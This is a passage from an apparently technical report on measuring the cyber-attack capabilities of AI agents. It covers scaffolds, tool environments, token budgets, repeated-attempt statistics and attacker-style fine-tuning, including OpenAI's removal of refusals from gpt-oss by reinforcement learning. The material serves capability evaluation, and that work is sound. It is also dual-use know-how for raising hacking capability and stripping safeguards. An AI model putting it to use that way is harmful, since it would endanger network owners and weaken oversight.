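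The top two models, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, solved 59% and 52% of the challenges, a smaller gap than the gain from a better-equipped environment. Merves and colleagues caution that scores also reflect how well each model works with the agent's tools and the model provider's interface. Part of the gap may therefore come from compatibility rather than skill. The benchmark's challenges date from 2017 to 2023, so models may also have seen published solutions.

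A real attacker can install the same security tools for free, so a test without them underestimates what almost any reference attacker could do, except perhaps the novice. Turtayev and colleagues chose tools by reading the logs and installing the programs that the model had tried to use. In their experiment, however, removing the extra packages reduced the number of tasks solved by only three. On these easier challenges, the agent could often manage with the tools that remained.

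Prompt advice was less useful. Merves and colleagues tested task-specific prompts generated by a model, as well as tips for each category of challenge, and both often lowered scores in well-equipped environments. This may be because general advice distracts a capable model from a better approach it would have found itself, though the result does not establish this.

UK AISI's instruction to exhaust prompting techniques is still sensible, because prompts take little effort to test and a weak attacker can write them. Evaluators should also test removing advice from prompts, especially advice they wrote for an older model. The International Network notes that a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another. It therefore recommends scoring every model the same way but letting the prompts differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance.

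### Planning and cooperating agents

Turtayev and colleagues' most successful change was ReAct, a method in which the agent writes down its reasoning before each action. With ReAct, GPT-4o completed 83% of the tasks. The score rose to 95% after they added more turns and a planning step in which a second model, o1-preview, wrote the plan. Planning alone contributed little: the agent solved 78 tasks without a plan and 79 when GPT-4o wrote its own plan. Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of attack and keeps the most promising, did no better. Merves and colleagues also found no meaningful benefit from assigning planning and execution to different models.

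Some designs divide the work among several agents. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) compares two systems on NYU CTF Bench. D-CIPHER, which uses three kinds of agent, scored 19.0%, and EnIGMA, a single agent with interactive tools, scored 13.5%. The survey attributes the difference to D-CIPHER's division of labour. This is plausible, but comparing two complete systems cannot isolate the effect of one feature unless they are otherwise identical.

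David and Gervais (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*. They built ten small web services and ten small compiled programs, each with one vulnerability. They tested five architectures on every program, with and without access to its source code, using each of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2, for a total of 600 runs. A run succeeded if the system named the right flaw and demonstrated it. In the table, the cost per run is the reported cost per success multiplied by the success rate.

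| Architecture | How it works | Success rate | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Lists suspected flaws and tests them in order | 50.8% | $0.03 |
| Independent agents | Three agents work separately, and the system keeps the best result | 64.2% | $0.09 |
| Voting | Three agents vote on the likeliest flaw; the runner-up is the only fallback | 45.8% | $0.10 |
| Central planner | A planner chooses one suspected flaw for a specialist to test | 36.7% | $0.04 |
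| Hybrid | Two branches each test one suspected flaw, and the system keeps the better result | 51.7% | $0.08 |

The best architecture runs the single agent three times independently and keeps the best result, at about three times the cost. Voting cost slightly more and succeeded 18 percentage points less often. The central planner did worst, probably because it committed the whole run to its first guess. Three independent agents beat one by 20 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 33) when they could not see the source code, but by only about 7 points when they could, with an interval that extended down to zero.

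The programs were only 15 to 44 lines long, so the results are weak evidence about large systems, where dividing the work might help agents handle more information than one of them can hold. Some of the failures were also suspiciously uniform. On four of the ten compiled programs, no run demonstrated the flaw. One of these was a 27-line program with a simple memory overflow, which all 15 runs with source access correctly identified. David and Gervais interpret such cases as difficulty in completing an exploit. The cause could also be the tools or the way the system confirms an exploit, and an evaluator should rule that out before blaming the models.

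### Comparing scaffolds at an equal budget

Elaborate scaffolds usually use more tokens than plain ones, and using more tokens often raises the score by itself. Turtayev and colleagues' baseline solved 26 tasks when GPT-4o had one attempt and 43 when it had ten. David and Gervais cite work by Tran and Kiela on reasoning tasks outside security, in which some apparent gains from multiple agents disappeared once single-agent and multi-agent systems could use the same number of thinking tokens.

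The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. A baseline agent gets one attempt of up to 1 million tokens at each of 100 tasks. It always solves 24 of them, solves another 30 with a probability of 20% each, and never solves the remaining 46. Its expected score is

24 + 30 × 0.2 = 30.

A new scaffold with a planner and three workers uses up to 4 million tokens per task and solves 42. This looks like a gain of 12 tasks. Now let the baseline make four independent attempts at each task, which also uses up to 4 million tokens. It solves a task if any attempt recovers the flag, so its expected score is

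24 + 30 × (1 − 0.8⁴) ≈ 42.

The scaffold no longer has an advantage. An attacker who can use 4 million tokens per task can still reach 42, so the result remains valid evidence for a lower bound. But it does not show that planning and division of labour added anything, and the evaluator would be wrong to expect a further gain from giving the scaffold's agents more attempts on top of the baseline's.

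A fair comparison has to count every token, including those used by the planner, the workers and any discarded attempts. If a scaffold mixes cheap and expensive models, money is a better measure than tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* also separates spending on the model from spending on tools. The evaluator should also try giving the baseline one long attempt instead of several short ones, because success on UK AISI's ranges kept rising as the available compute increased.

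Some scaffold gains remain after accounting for budget. Turtayev and colleagues' improved agent solved 77 tasks with five attempts of ten turns each, while the baseline solved 43 with twice as many attempts of the same length. The comparison isn't exact, because the improved agent read more text per turn and used plans from o1-preview, but budget alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 34 tasks.

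### Crowdsourced elicitation

Turtayev and colleagues presented their 95% as evidence that earlier studies had missed much of what models could do. Google DeepMind had reported 29% on InterCode-CTF with Gemini 1.0, the benchmark's creators 40% with GPT-4, and the EnIGMA team 72%. These comparisons overstate the gap somewhat. EnIGMA's score was out of all 100 tasks, including those that Turtayev and colleagues dropped. If all 72 of its successes were among the 85 tasks they kept, its score on those tasks would be 85%. Turtayev and colleagues also tuned their agent on the same 85 tasks they reported, and they suspected that models had seen some of the solutions in training. When they told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, although seven of these came within two turns and may have been easy.

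Still, they reasonably concluded that a single team can easily overlook improvements that another team would find. Palisade then tested a possible remedy. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two competitions in March 2025 that were open to outside teams' agents. The first had 20 challenges, a 48-hour limit and a prize pool of $7,500. Palisade chose challenges that it expected an AI to solve about half the time, based on trials with its own ReAct and planning agent. That agent solved 14 challenges, and four of the seven agents in the contest solved 19.

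The amount of engineering behind these four scores varied widely. One team had spent about 500 hours on the scaffold for its agent, CAI. Another contestant spent 17 hours adapting existing software. A third entry was Anthropic's off-the-shelf Claude Code with a prompt from Palisade about solving such challenges.

The second competition, Cyber Apocalypse, had 62 harder and more varied challenges. CAI solved 20, Claude Code five, and Palisade's own agent two. Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade had not designed its software to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. A pilot run should catch such a gross failure. However, this limitation can't fully explain the low scores, because Claude Code solved only five challenges even though roughly 20 did not need an external machine.

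Petrov and Volkov propose elicitation bounties, in which an evaluator pays outsiders for getting better results from a model. UK AISI had already launched a bounty for new evaluations and agent scaffolds in November 2024. Bounties are attractive because outsiders bring different assumptions and the organiser pays only for results. However, the $7,500 does not cover the contestants' labour, which included 500 hours by CAI.

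Bounties also may not attract the people with the best methods. Palisade invited nine companies that build hacking agents and none accepted, though one uninvited company joined. Petrov and Volkov suggest that the companies that stayed out had no need to prove themselves in public. For an unreleased model, the developer would also have to give contestants access, possibly to a version without safeguards, which carries security risks. As with any best-of-many score, the organiser should rerun the winning agent on new tasks.

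### Whether scaffolds matter less as models improve

If stronger models need less help, evaluators could save effort by using a plain agent. Testing this claim requires an old model and a new one, each with a plain scaffold and an elaborate one. The claim is true if

(elaborate − plain) for the new model < (elaborate − plain) for the old model,

where each term is a success rate and all four agents have the same budget. The tasks must also be hard enough to leave room for improvement. None of these studies ran that experiment, so the evidence is indirect.

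Several results support the claim. Off-the-shelf Claude Code matched CAI in the first Palisade competition. Merves and colleagues found that prompt advice often hurt recent models, and David and Gervais found that coordination added nothing over independent attempts. The best score in the original NYU CTF Bench paper was 5%, with GPT-4. D-CIPHER later reached 19% on the benchmark, and Merves and colleagues reached 59% with newer models and a framework they built from D-CIPHER. Their tools explain some of the 40-point rise, but the newer models probably explain more. *CyberEvolver* notes that published scores on this benchmark are not strictly comparable, because papers use different protocols as well as different models.

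Other results suggest that scaffolds still matter. CAI solved four times as many Cyber Apocalypse challenges as Claude Code, so the tie in the first competition may have arisen only because its challenges were too easy to separate the agents. The 9.5-point gain from Kali Linux came with models from late 2025. Booz Allen's attack harness brought a low-ranked model close to the leader. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), third parties have reportedly used scaffolding to reveal greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-release tests had measured.

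The disagreement is partly about what counts as an elaborate scaffold, since Claude Code itself took a lot of engineering to build. The evidence best supports a narrower claim, that prompt advice and coordination between agents add little for recent models on short tasks. A good working environment and reliable connections to the target still help a lot. It remains unclear how much scaffolding helps in long attacks on large networks.

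Booz Allen's result is also a reason not to compare scaffolds only on the models that do best with a single agent, which is a common way of saving money. Zhang, Perry and colleagues, for example, tested eight models with one agent, then compared four scaffolds on only the top two. This is efficient if scaffolds help every model about equally, but it can miss a weaker model that would benefit far more from the right scaffold. The *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) tested more widely, running 14 models in 80 agent configurations, and found highly variable performance.

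### When to stop

Building on the standard that Goemans and colleagues set, an evaluator may reasonably stop improving the agent after meeting four conditions:

- The logs from the tuning tasks no longer show gross failures.
- The agent has the tools that the reference attacker would have.
- The evaluator has tried the known methods that this attacker could afford, including simply making more attempts.
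- Several different kinds of change in a row have brought no clear gain.

The evaluator then freezes the design and runs the agent on the held-out tasks. If the evaluator redesigns the agent because of a fault revealed in this final run, those tasks have become tuning tasks, and an unbiased score requires new held-out tasks. The evaluator can repair an obvious fault in the test itself, such as a crashed server, without replacing the tasks, and disclose the repair.

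Deciding when to stop redesigning an agent is separate from deciding when to stop collecting runs. UK AISI's tool optstop helps with the second decision by continuing to run a test where uncertainty is high and stopping where the estimate is precise or stable. But a precise estimate of one agent's score doesn't show whether a better agent would score higher. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, by UK AISI's evaluation scientists, warns that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would solve more tasks, or how much each further unit of effort would gain. Evaluators can supply some of this information by recording the score against the hours spent, along with the changes that failed.

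A flat curve is still weak evidence that the agent has reached the model's maximum. On a tuning set of 30 tasks, an improvement of three percentage points is about one more solved task, which is hard to distinguish from variation between runs. Ten such improvements could together add 30 points. The tasks may also be too easy to show further progress. Palisade's agent had reached 95% on InterCode-CTF and then fell well behind other teams' agents on new challenges.

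A team also tends to search among ideas it already knows, and someone may invent a better scaffold after the evaluation ends. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that regulation should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. They add that developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions well. A developer who relies on a plateau should therefore report how many independent teams reached it, how different their methods were, and how much work each team did after its last real gain.

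## Setting the compute budget and the number of attempts

Even after the evaluator has frozen the agent, the agent's success rate depends on how many tokens it can use per attempt and how many attempts it gets. An attacker can increase both by paying more, without any extra skill, so the evaluator must decide how much to spend before treating a failure as evidence that the agent can't do the task.

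### Capability as a curve

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends describing a model by a curve that shows its score at every budget rather than by a single score. A set of long runs is enough to draw one. The height of the curve at t tokens is

S(t) = runs that succeeded within t tokens ÷ all runs.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts of up to 50 million tokens each and succeeds in three of them, after 4 million, 12 million and 31 million tokens. The success rate is 10% for a budget of 5 million tokens per attempt, 20% for 20 million and 30% for 50 million. An evaluator who had stopped every attempt at 5 million tokens would have reported 10%.

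Reading the curve off long runs takes less compute than doing separate short runs, but the two methods give the same answer only if the agent's behaviour depends only on what has already happened. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, pointed out in a July 2026 note on metrics that an agent that expects to have 5 million tokens may work differently from one that expects 50 million. METR thinks agents should ideally know their budget, though it is unsure how much difference this makes. An attacker can easily tell the agent its budget, so a curve taken from long runs may be somewhat too low at small budgets.

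Any measured score is only a lower bound on a model's capability, but it is a more serious problem to stop testing while the score is still rising with more compute or attempts. In that case the evaluator already knows how to get a higher score, and so does every attacker with the money to pay for it.

### Studies with larger budgets

In March 2026, UK AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tasks with far larger budgets than usual. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released before November 2025 gained from the larger budgets, but models released that month gained more. The newer models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the budget that evaluators typically allow. Agents solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million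 to 50 million tokens.

UK AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Individual runs were affordable. UK AISI paid about $10 per run on average and at most $60, while some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 per run. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each. UK AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that it could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

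In UK AISI's range study of the same month, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts and colleagues gave agents between 10 million and 100 million tokens per run, at a cost of up to about $80. In a passage that METR quotes, they suggest that newer models make faster progress early in a run and also keep going where older models stopped. An attacker could make up for slower progress by spending more on an older model, but the second difference means that some results may be out of that model's reach at any realistic price.

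In the broadest study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues compared compute budgets across seven benchmarks and 12 models. They ran six models on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. For cyber, they reused earlier UK AISI data from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, and from five models on a cyber range, with up to 100 million. Each model made five attempts at each cyber task and ten at each other task.

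The new runs combined larger budgets with two other simple changes. Context compaction replaces the early part of a long run with a summary written by the model, so the agent can continue when its full history is too long to process at once. Repeated submission lets the agent answer again after a wrong answer, up to 999 times. In half of the new runs, the agent learned whether each answer was correct. It always did in the cyber runs, which is realistic because a recovered flag is easy to check.

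All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks when they reached 50 million tokens. A regression across the models suggests that, for tasks of average difficulty, the newest could reliably solve 49 percentage points more of the tasks than the oldest (reliably means in at least two of the five runs). On the tasks each could solve, the newest succeeded 22 points more often and needed only about a quarter of the output tokens. A small fixed budget will tend to understate newer models' capability more, because many of the hard tasks they can now solve take a long time.

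Larger budgets helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, though the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, raising the limit from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. UK AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit. If so, cyber evaluations are among those where a low limit would most understate a model's capability.

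McFadyen and colleagues used one plain scaffold throughout and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. They also surveyed how other evaluators report budgets and found that, of 61 published sources on the seven benchmarks, 69% gave no token limit and 56% did not say how many times the model attempted each task. Without these details, readers cannot tell where a score lies on the curve of performance against budget.

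### Results on "The Last Ones"

UK AISI's 32-step cyber range, "The Last Ones", shows that the token limit can determine whether a model succeeds. The agent starts with access to a simulated corporate network and has to steal data from a protected database, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures.

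The table gives the number of complete attacks in runs of up to 100 million tokens. The results come from UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a report in the news outlet The Decoder, and UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The intervals are calculated from the counts.

| Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the success rate |
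|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, version tested in April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 report | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The intervals overlap too much to rank these models by the counts alone. The number of steps completed is more informative. The April version of Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, completed 16. Since three of the Mythos Preview runs completed all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, just over half.

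The Decoder reports that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, almost complete the range. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which matters because attackers can use open-weight models to avoid a developer's safeguards. UK AISI says its results may slightly underestimate the open models because it did not tune its set-up for them.

### Repeated attempts

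An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

because all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. With three successes in ten runs, the best estimate of p is 0.30, so five attempts succeed with a probability of

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

Uncertainty in p makes pass@5 uncertain too. The 95% interval for p runs from about 0.07 to 0.65, which corresponds to pass@5 values of about 0.29 to 0.99. If an evaluator reports only the point estimate of 0.83, readers cannot see that ten runs barely distinguish an attack that usually fails in all five attempts from one that almost always succeeds at least once.

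Researchers often use a different estimator, as McFadyen and colleagues do. It calculates the probability that five runs chosen at random from the ten would include at least one of the three successes. Of the 252 possible selections, 21 contain only failures, so the probability is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. This estimator is correct on average over many experiments, whereas inserting the estimated p into the formula gives values that are slightly too low on average. However, it can't estimate success over more attempts than the evaluator made, and an attacker may well make more.

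Repeated attempts matter most when the evaluator has seen no successes. Ten failures in ten runs still allow a p of up to about 0.26, and at that rate 20 attempts would succeed with a probability of more than 0.99. For n failures in n runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the attacker's chance of success in k attempts has a simple form:

1 − 0.05^(k/n).

If the attacker makes as many attempts as the evaluator did, the upper bound on the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 95%, so the evaluator has ruled out almost nothing. Lowering the bound to 5% takes about 58 failed runs for every attempt the attacker can make, or nearly 1,170 runs for an attacker who can make 20. At $80 a run, the cost in UK AISI's range study, the novice with a $1,000 budget could afford 12 attempts. An evaluator would need about 700 failures, costing $56,000, to show that all 12 would probably fail. Repetition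 alone is therefore a very expensive way to support an inability argument, even for the weakest reference attacker.

### When the formula misleads

The pass@k formula assumes that attempts are independent, that the chance of success per attempt, p, stays constant, and that the attacker can recognise a success. All three assumptions can fail, and the formula can then overestimate or underestimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

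Calculating pass@k from the average success rate across tasks gives too high a figure when the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 30%, but five attempts at each task would solve only about 49% of them, not the 83% calculated from that average. The evaluator should calculate pass@k for each task separately and then average the results. The figure can also be too high for a single task if every attempt fails at the same obstacle.

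A failed attempt on a network may also produce a password or a map that the next attempt can use, as happened when an agent in Sperisen and colleagues' work built on another model's progress. Later attempts then have a better chance than the first, so the formula's estimate is too low.

Real defenders make failure costly. Let d be the probability that a failed attempt alerts the defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good. The probability of ever succeeding against that target, however many attempts the attacker can afford, is

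p / (p + d(1 − p)).

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has probability d of being detected and ending the attack. If p is 0.3 and d is 0.5, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is only 46%, whereas an attacker whose failures went undetected would eventually succeed. This limit applies to a single target, and a criminal group willing to attack any of a thousand similar companies can move on to the next one. UK AISI notes that its ranges have no active defenders and no penalties for triggering alerts, so they can't be used to estimate d.

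*StealthBench* (2026) estimates how much discretion adds to the cost of solving hacking tasks. A panel of three AI models judged whether agents had solved each task and whether they had done so discreetly. GLM 5.2 cost $0.31 per solved task and $0.54 per task solved discreetly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discretion multiplied the cost by about 1.8. These estimates rely on the models' judgment rather than a security team's reactions. Even if that judgment is accurate, a cost that less than doubles would not deter many attackers.

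An attacker can usually tell when an attack has succeeded, because they have the stolen file or control of an administrator's account. It is harder to tell which answers are correct when an agent returns a hundred possible vulnerabilities in a program that the attacker cannot run. METR quotes a finding by Brown and colleagues from other domains that, without an automatic check, common methods of choosing among many answers stop improving after several hundred answers. An evaluator who counts any correct answer among a hundred as a success should make sure that the reference attacker could also identify it.

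### One long attempt or several short ones

An attacker with a fixed number of tokens has to choose between one long run and several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth of the length on the five non-cyber benchmarks. On the three where agents worked with tools in a persistent environment, ten short runs scored higher than one long run only at budgets of several million tokens or more, and by only three to six points at the largest budget. The newest models gained least from dividing the budget, and a few of them scored lower when it was divided.

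McFadyen and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on the cyber tasks, but the results from "The Last Ones" support the same conclusion. One run of 100 million tokens by the April version of Mythos Preview has roughly a 30% chance of completing the attack. Ten runs of 10 million tokens would have almost no chance, because no model has completed it with fewer than 30 million. On the small programs that David and Gervais used, however, three independent attempts were clearly better than one. Evaluators should first make each attempt long enough for the agent to finish the task, then add more attempts.

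### Choosing a budget from the value of the target

How much an attacker would pay depends on what the target is worth. Let V be its value to the attacker and C the full cost of one attempt. An attempt is profitable on average if

p × V > C,

or equivalently if C/p, the expected cost of one success, is less than V. Erol and colleagues, whom METR cites, call this ratio the cost-of-pass. Irregular estimates the same quantity by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes.

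An attack would not pay if p, the probability that a run succeeds, is below C/V, where C is the cost of a run and V is the value of the target. To show this with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs about 3V/C failures in a row. If tokens are the only cost, the evaluator will spend about three times the value of the target, whatever the price of a run.

Suppose a criminal group values a company's data at $200,000 and a run costs $80 in tokens. The evaluator would need about 7,500 failed runs, costing $600,000. If each attempt also costs the group $1,000 for new servers and staff time, the break-even success rate rises to 0.54%. The evaluator then needs only about 555 failed runs, which cost roughly $44,000 because the evaluator pays only for tokens. This is one reason to include every cost in C, as METR recommends, although overestimating the attacker's costs would make the test too lenient.

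When a state service wants a target that has no market price, the evaluator can base the budget on what the same result would cost with human staff. Suppose 20 hours of expert work cost $2,000 and each attempt with the model cost $80. The service could then make 25 attempts before the model became more expensive. METR suggests a related measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the largest sum at which a model does at least as well as people given the same money. Below that sum, the attacker has reason to use the model. A budget based on human costs may still be too low for a service that has money to spare but too few experts.

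Token prices are unlikely to constrain a well-funded attacker. On Zero Energy, a range with much stronger defences, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The criminal group's $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 such runs. Evaluators can rarely match that, so they should choose the length of each attempt with the attacker in mind and accept making fewer attempts.

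Irregular and UK AISI propose setting each run's token budget at the level that gives the lowest cost per success. The cost per success is high when the budget is very small, because almost no run succeeds, and when it is very large, because the evaluator pays to continue runs that have already gone wrong. This method represents an attacker who can choose among many similar targets well, but it can underestimate one who wants a particular target. If a task takes 40 million tokens, no run will succeed with a budget of 10 million, and an attacker who needs that task done will pay for the longer run even if shorter runs have a lower cost per success across all tasks.

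*Beyond Success Rate* shows how the cost of additional successes rises with the spending limit. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an inexpensive open-weight model, attempted 39 Cybench tasks three times each, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. It succeeded in 86.4% of attempts, and would have succeeded in 76.1% with a limit of $0.80. The reported totals imply that the first 89 successes cost about $0.34 each, including the cost of failures, and the 12 additional successes under the higher limit cost about $1.50 each. A company choosing a tool might set the limit at $0.80, but an attacker probably would not, because $1.50 per additional success is trivial compared with the value of almost any real target.

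The study also shows why evaluators should compare models at the attacker's budget. GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate, 94.1%, and most of its successes cost less than $0.80. At $2.10, DeepSeek v4 Flash outperformed Claude Opus 4.8, which succeeded in 76.2% of attempts, but at $0.80 DeepSeek's success rate was no higher than Opus 4.8's at $2.10. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in only 9.4% of attempts because it refused 106 of the 117, and a larger budget would not have changed that.

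### Telling a plateau from a cap

If the curve has flattened, a larger budget may not be worth paying for. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

The gain, g, is the number of percentage points that the score would rise with ten times the budget if the slope stayed the same. The curve counts as flat if g is below 1. An agent whose success rate rises from 40% to 43% between 25 million and 50 million tokens has a g of about 10, so its success rate is still rising quickly.

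This rule is stricter than it looks, because a single run can decide whether a model has reached a plateau on the capture-the-flag tasks. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks make 355 runs, and one extra success during the last doubling gives a g of 0.94, while two give 1.9. The finding that all ten models were still improving is fairly persuasive because it is so consistent, but the same result for one model would be weak evidence.

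On "The Last Ones", one extra step in any of five or ten runs puts g above 1. McFadyen and colleagues found that two of the five models had stopped improving there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, apparently the limit of its ability, and the newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high score. UK AISI had found that the April version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. Part of the difference between the two results may be that a run cannot improve after completing all 32 steps, so a curve near the top of the scale flattens whatever the model's ability.

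The evaluator should also look at how the failed runs ended. If most ran out of tokens while still making progress, the token limit stopped them and the true plateau is higher. If the agents gave up or kept repeating the same answer, more tokens in the same run would probably not help. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs with feedback, 39% of the failures on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, ended because the agent ran out of tokens, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs. A limit on turns or time, or a poor method of summarising the agent's history, can also flatten the curve, so the evaluator should relax those limits and improve the summarising method before concluding that extra compute doesn't help.

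The longest tasks are the most likely to hit the limit. UK AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long one would take billions. When most tasks in a test are short, the average score can therefore look flat as the budget grows, even though the agent is still running out of tokens on the few long ones. UK AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether a model keeps solving additional tasks as the budget grows.

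A low token limit is useful for comparing models. UK AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks how quickly the length of tasks that models can complete is doubling, because without the limit recent models solve nearly every task and the test no longer distinguishes between them. UK AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do, so scores from such a test should not be used as estimates of maximum capability.

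### Extrapolating beyond the budget

When an attacker has a larger compute budget than the evaluator, the evaluator might extrapolate from scores at smaller budgets, though this is risky. UK AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over 4.6 doublings of the token budget, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, the model would reach about 53% with a billion tokens.

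The projection could be wrong in either direction. The straight line has to flatten eventually, since no score can exceed 100%, and it will flatten sooner if the remaining tasks require knowledge that the model lacks. The April version of Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", UK AISI's other range, because it got stuck in one part of the network. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts. The improvement came from a better model, and it's unclear whether the older one would have got past that point with more tokens.

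Extending a flat curve can be just as misleading. No model completed the attack on "The Last Ones" with up to 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who extended that curve would have predicted no completions at 100 million. Yet the number of steps completed was rising over the same range. Partial progress is therefore a better basis for projections on long attacks than complete success, though even steady progress may stop at one difficult step.

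A projection may also extend beyond the longest task tested. UK AISI estimates the length of task, in human working time, that the best models can complete 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this estimate from about two hours to about 14. But when UK AISI described the task suite in May 2026, its longest task was 12 hours long. Unless UK AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation to tasks longer than any the models attempted.

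Projections are most defensible over a single doubling of the token budget, on a large and varied set of tasks, when many failed runs were still making progress when they reached the limit. The evaluator can test the method by fitting the curve to data from below, for example, 25 million tokens and checking whether it predicts the score at 50 million. UK AISI regards forecasting from runs with smaller budgets as an open problem, and METR warns that some curves may follow no consistent pattern. A projected score is not a lower bound, because nobody has observed it. Evaluators should report it separately from the measured curve and state the largest budget they tested.

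## Fine-tuning the model as an attacker could

Better prompts, tools and compute budgets leave a model's weights unchanged. An attacker who can alter the weights may get more out of the model, so an evaluator has to train it too. In attacker-style fine-tuning, the evaluator trains the model further to find out what such an attacker could achieve with it.

Fine-tuning tests are most clearly needed when a developer publishes a model's weights, because people can then share copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors, as UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before such a release. It also lists other changes attackers can make, such as editing the weights directly, merging the model with others, or training another model on its outputs.

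An evaluator may still need to fine-tune a model whose weights are private. If the reference attacker is a state service that could steal the weights, the evaluator has to assume it could also fine-tune them. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, training a model on examples that customers supply and hosting the result. The evaluator should then use the service with its normal checks switched on, because an attacker's examples would have to pass them. If neither case applies, it is reasonable to leave out fine-tuning, but the estimate then depends on the weights staying secure.

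### What training changes and what it costs

In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator trains the model to imitate worked examples. The computing can be cheap, and the main expense is often the examples, which an expert or a stronger model has to produce.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. Hacking tasks suit this method because a program can easily check a recovered flag. The evaluator doesn't have to write solutions, but needs many working tasks and has to run the model on them many times. The model also has to succeed occasionally, or training has nothing to reinforce. If the model solves a task once in a thousand attempts, 64 attempts have only about a 6% chance of producing a success.

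Self-training combines the two methods. The agent attempts practice tasks, and the attacker uses the successful runs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. This requires no outside expertise, but the examples contain only things the model already does some of the time.

Fine-tuning costs vary widely. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues used 7.1 GPU-hours for one round of self-training and its final test, or about $32 at their prices. (A GPU-hour is an hour on one of the processors that train and run models, here Nvidia's H100.) OpenAI modelled an attacker with a compute budget of at least $1 million.

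### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They simulated an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a seven-figure compute budget, and who could collect relevant data but could not build such a model from scratch. This attacker is closer to the state service than to the criminal group, whose $1 million has to cover a whole operation.

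The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reduce the model's refusals, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its scores on general benchmarks.

For the cyber version, the researchers then trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges at high-school, university and unclassified levels. The agent had a terminal with security tools and a web browser. The researchers blocked websites that contained solutions and any page that contained the flag, and they observed no cheating. They used Cybench to decide when to stop training, and kept a set of professional-level challenges and five cyber ranges for the final test.

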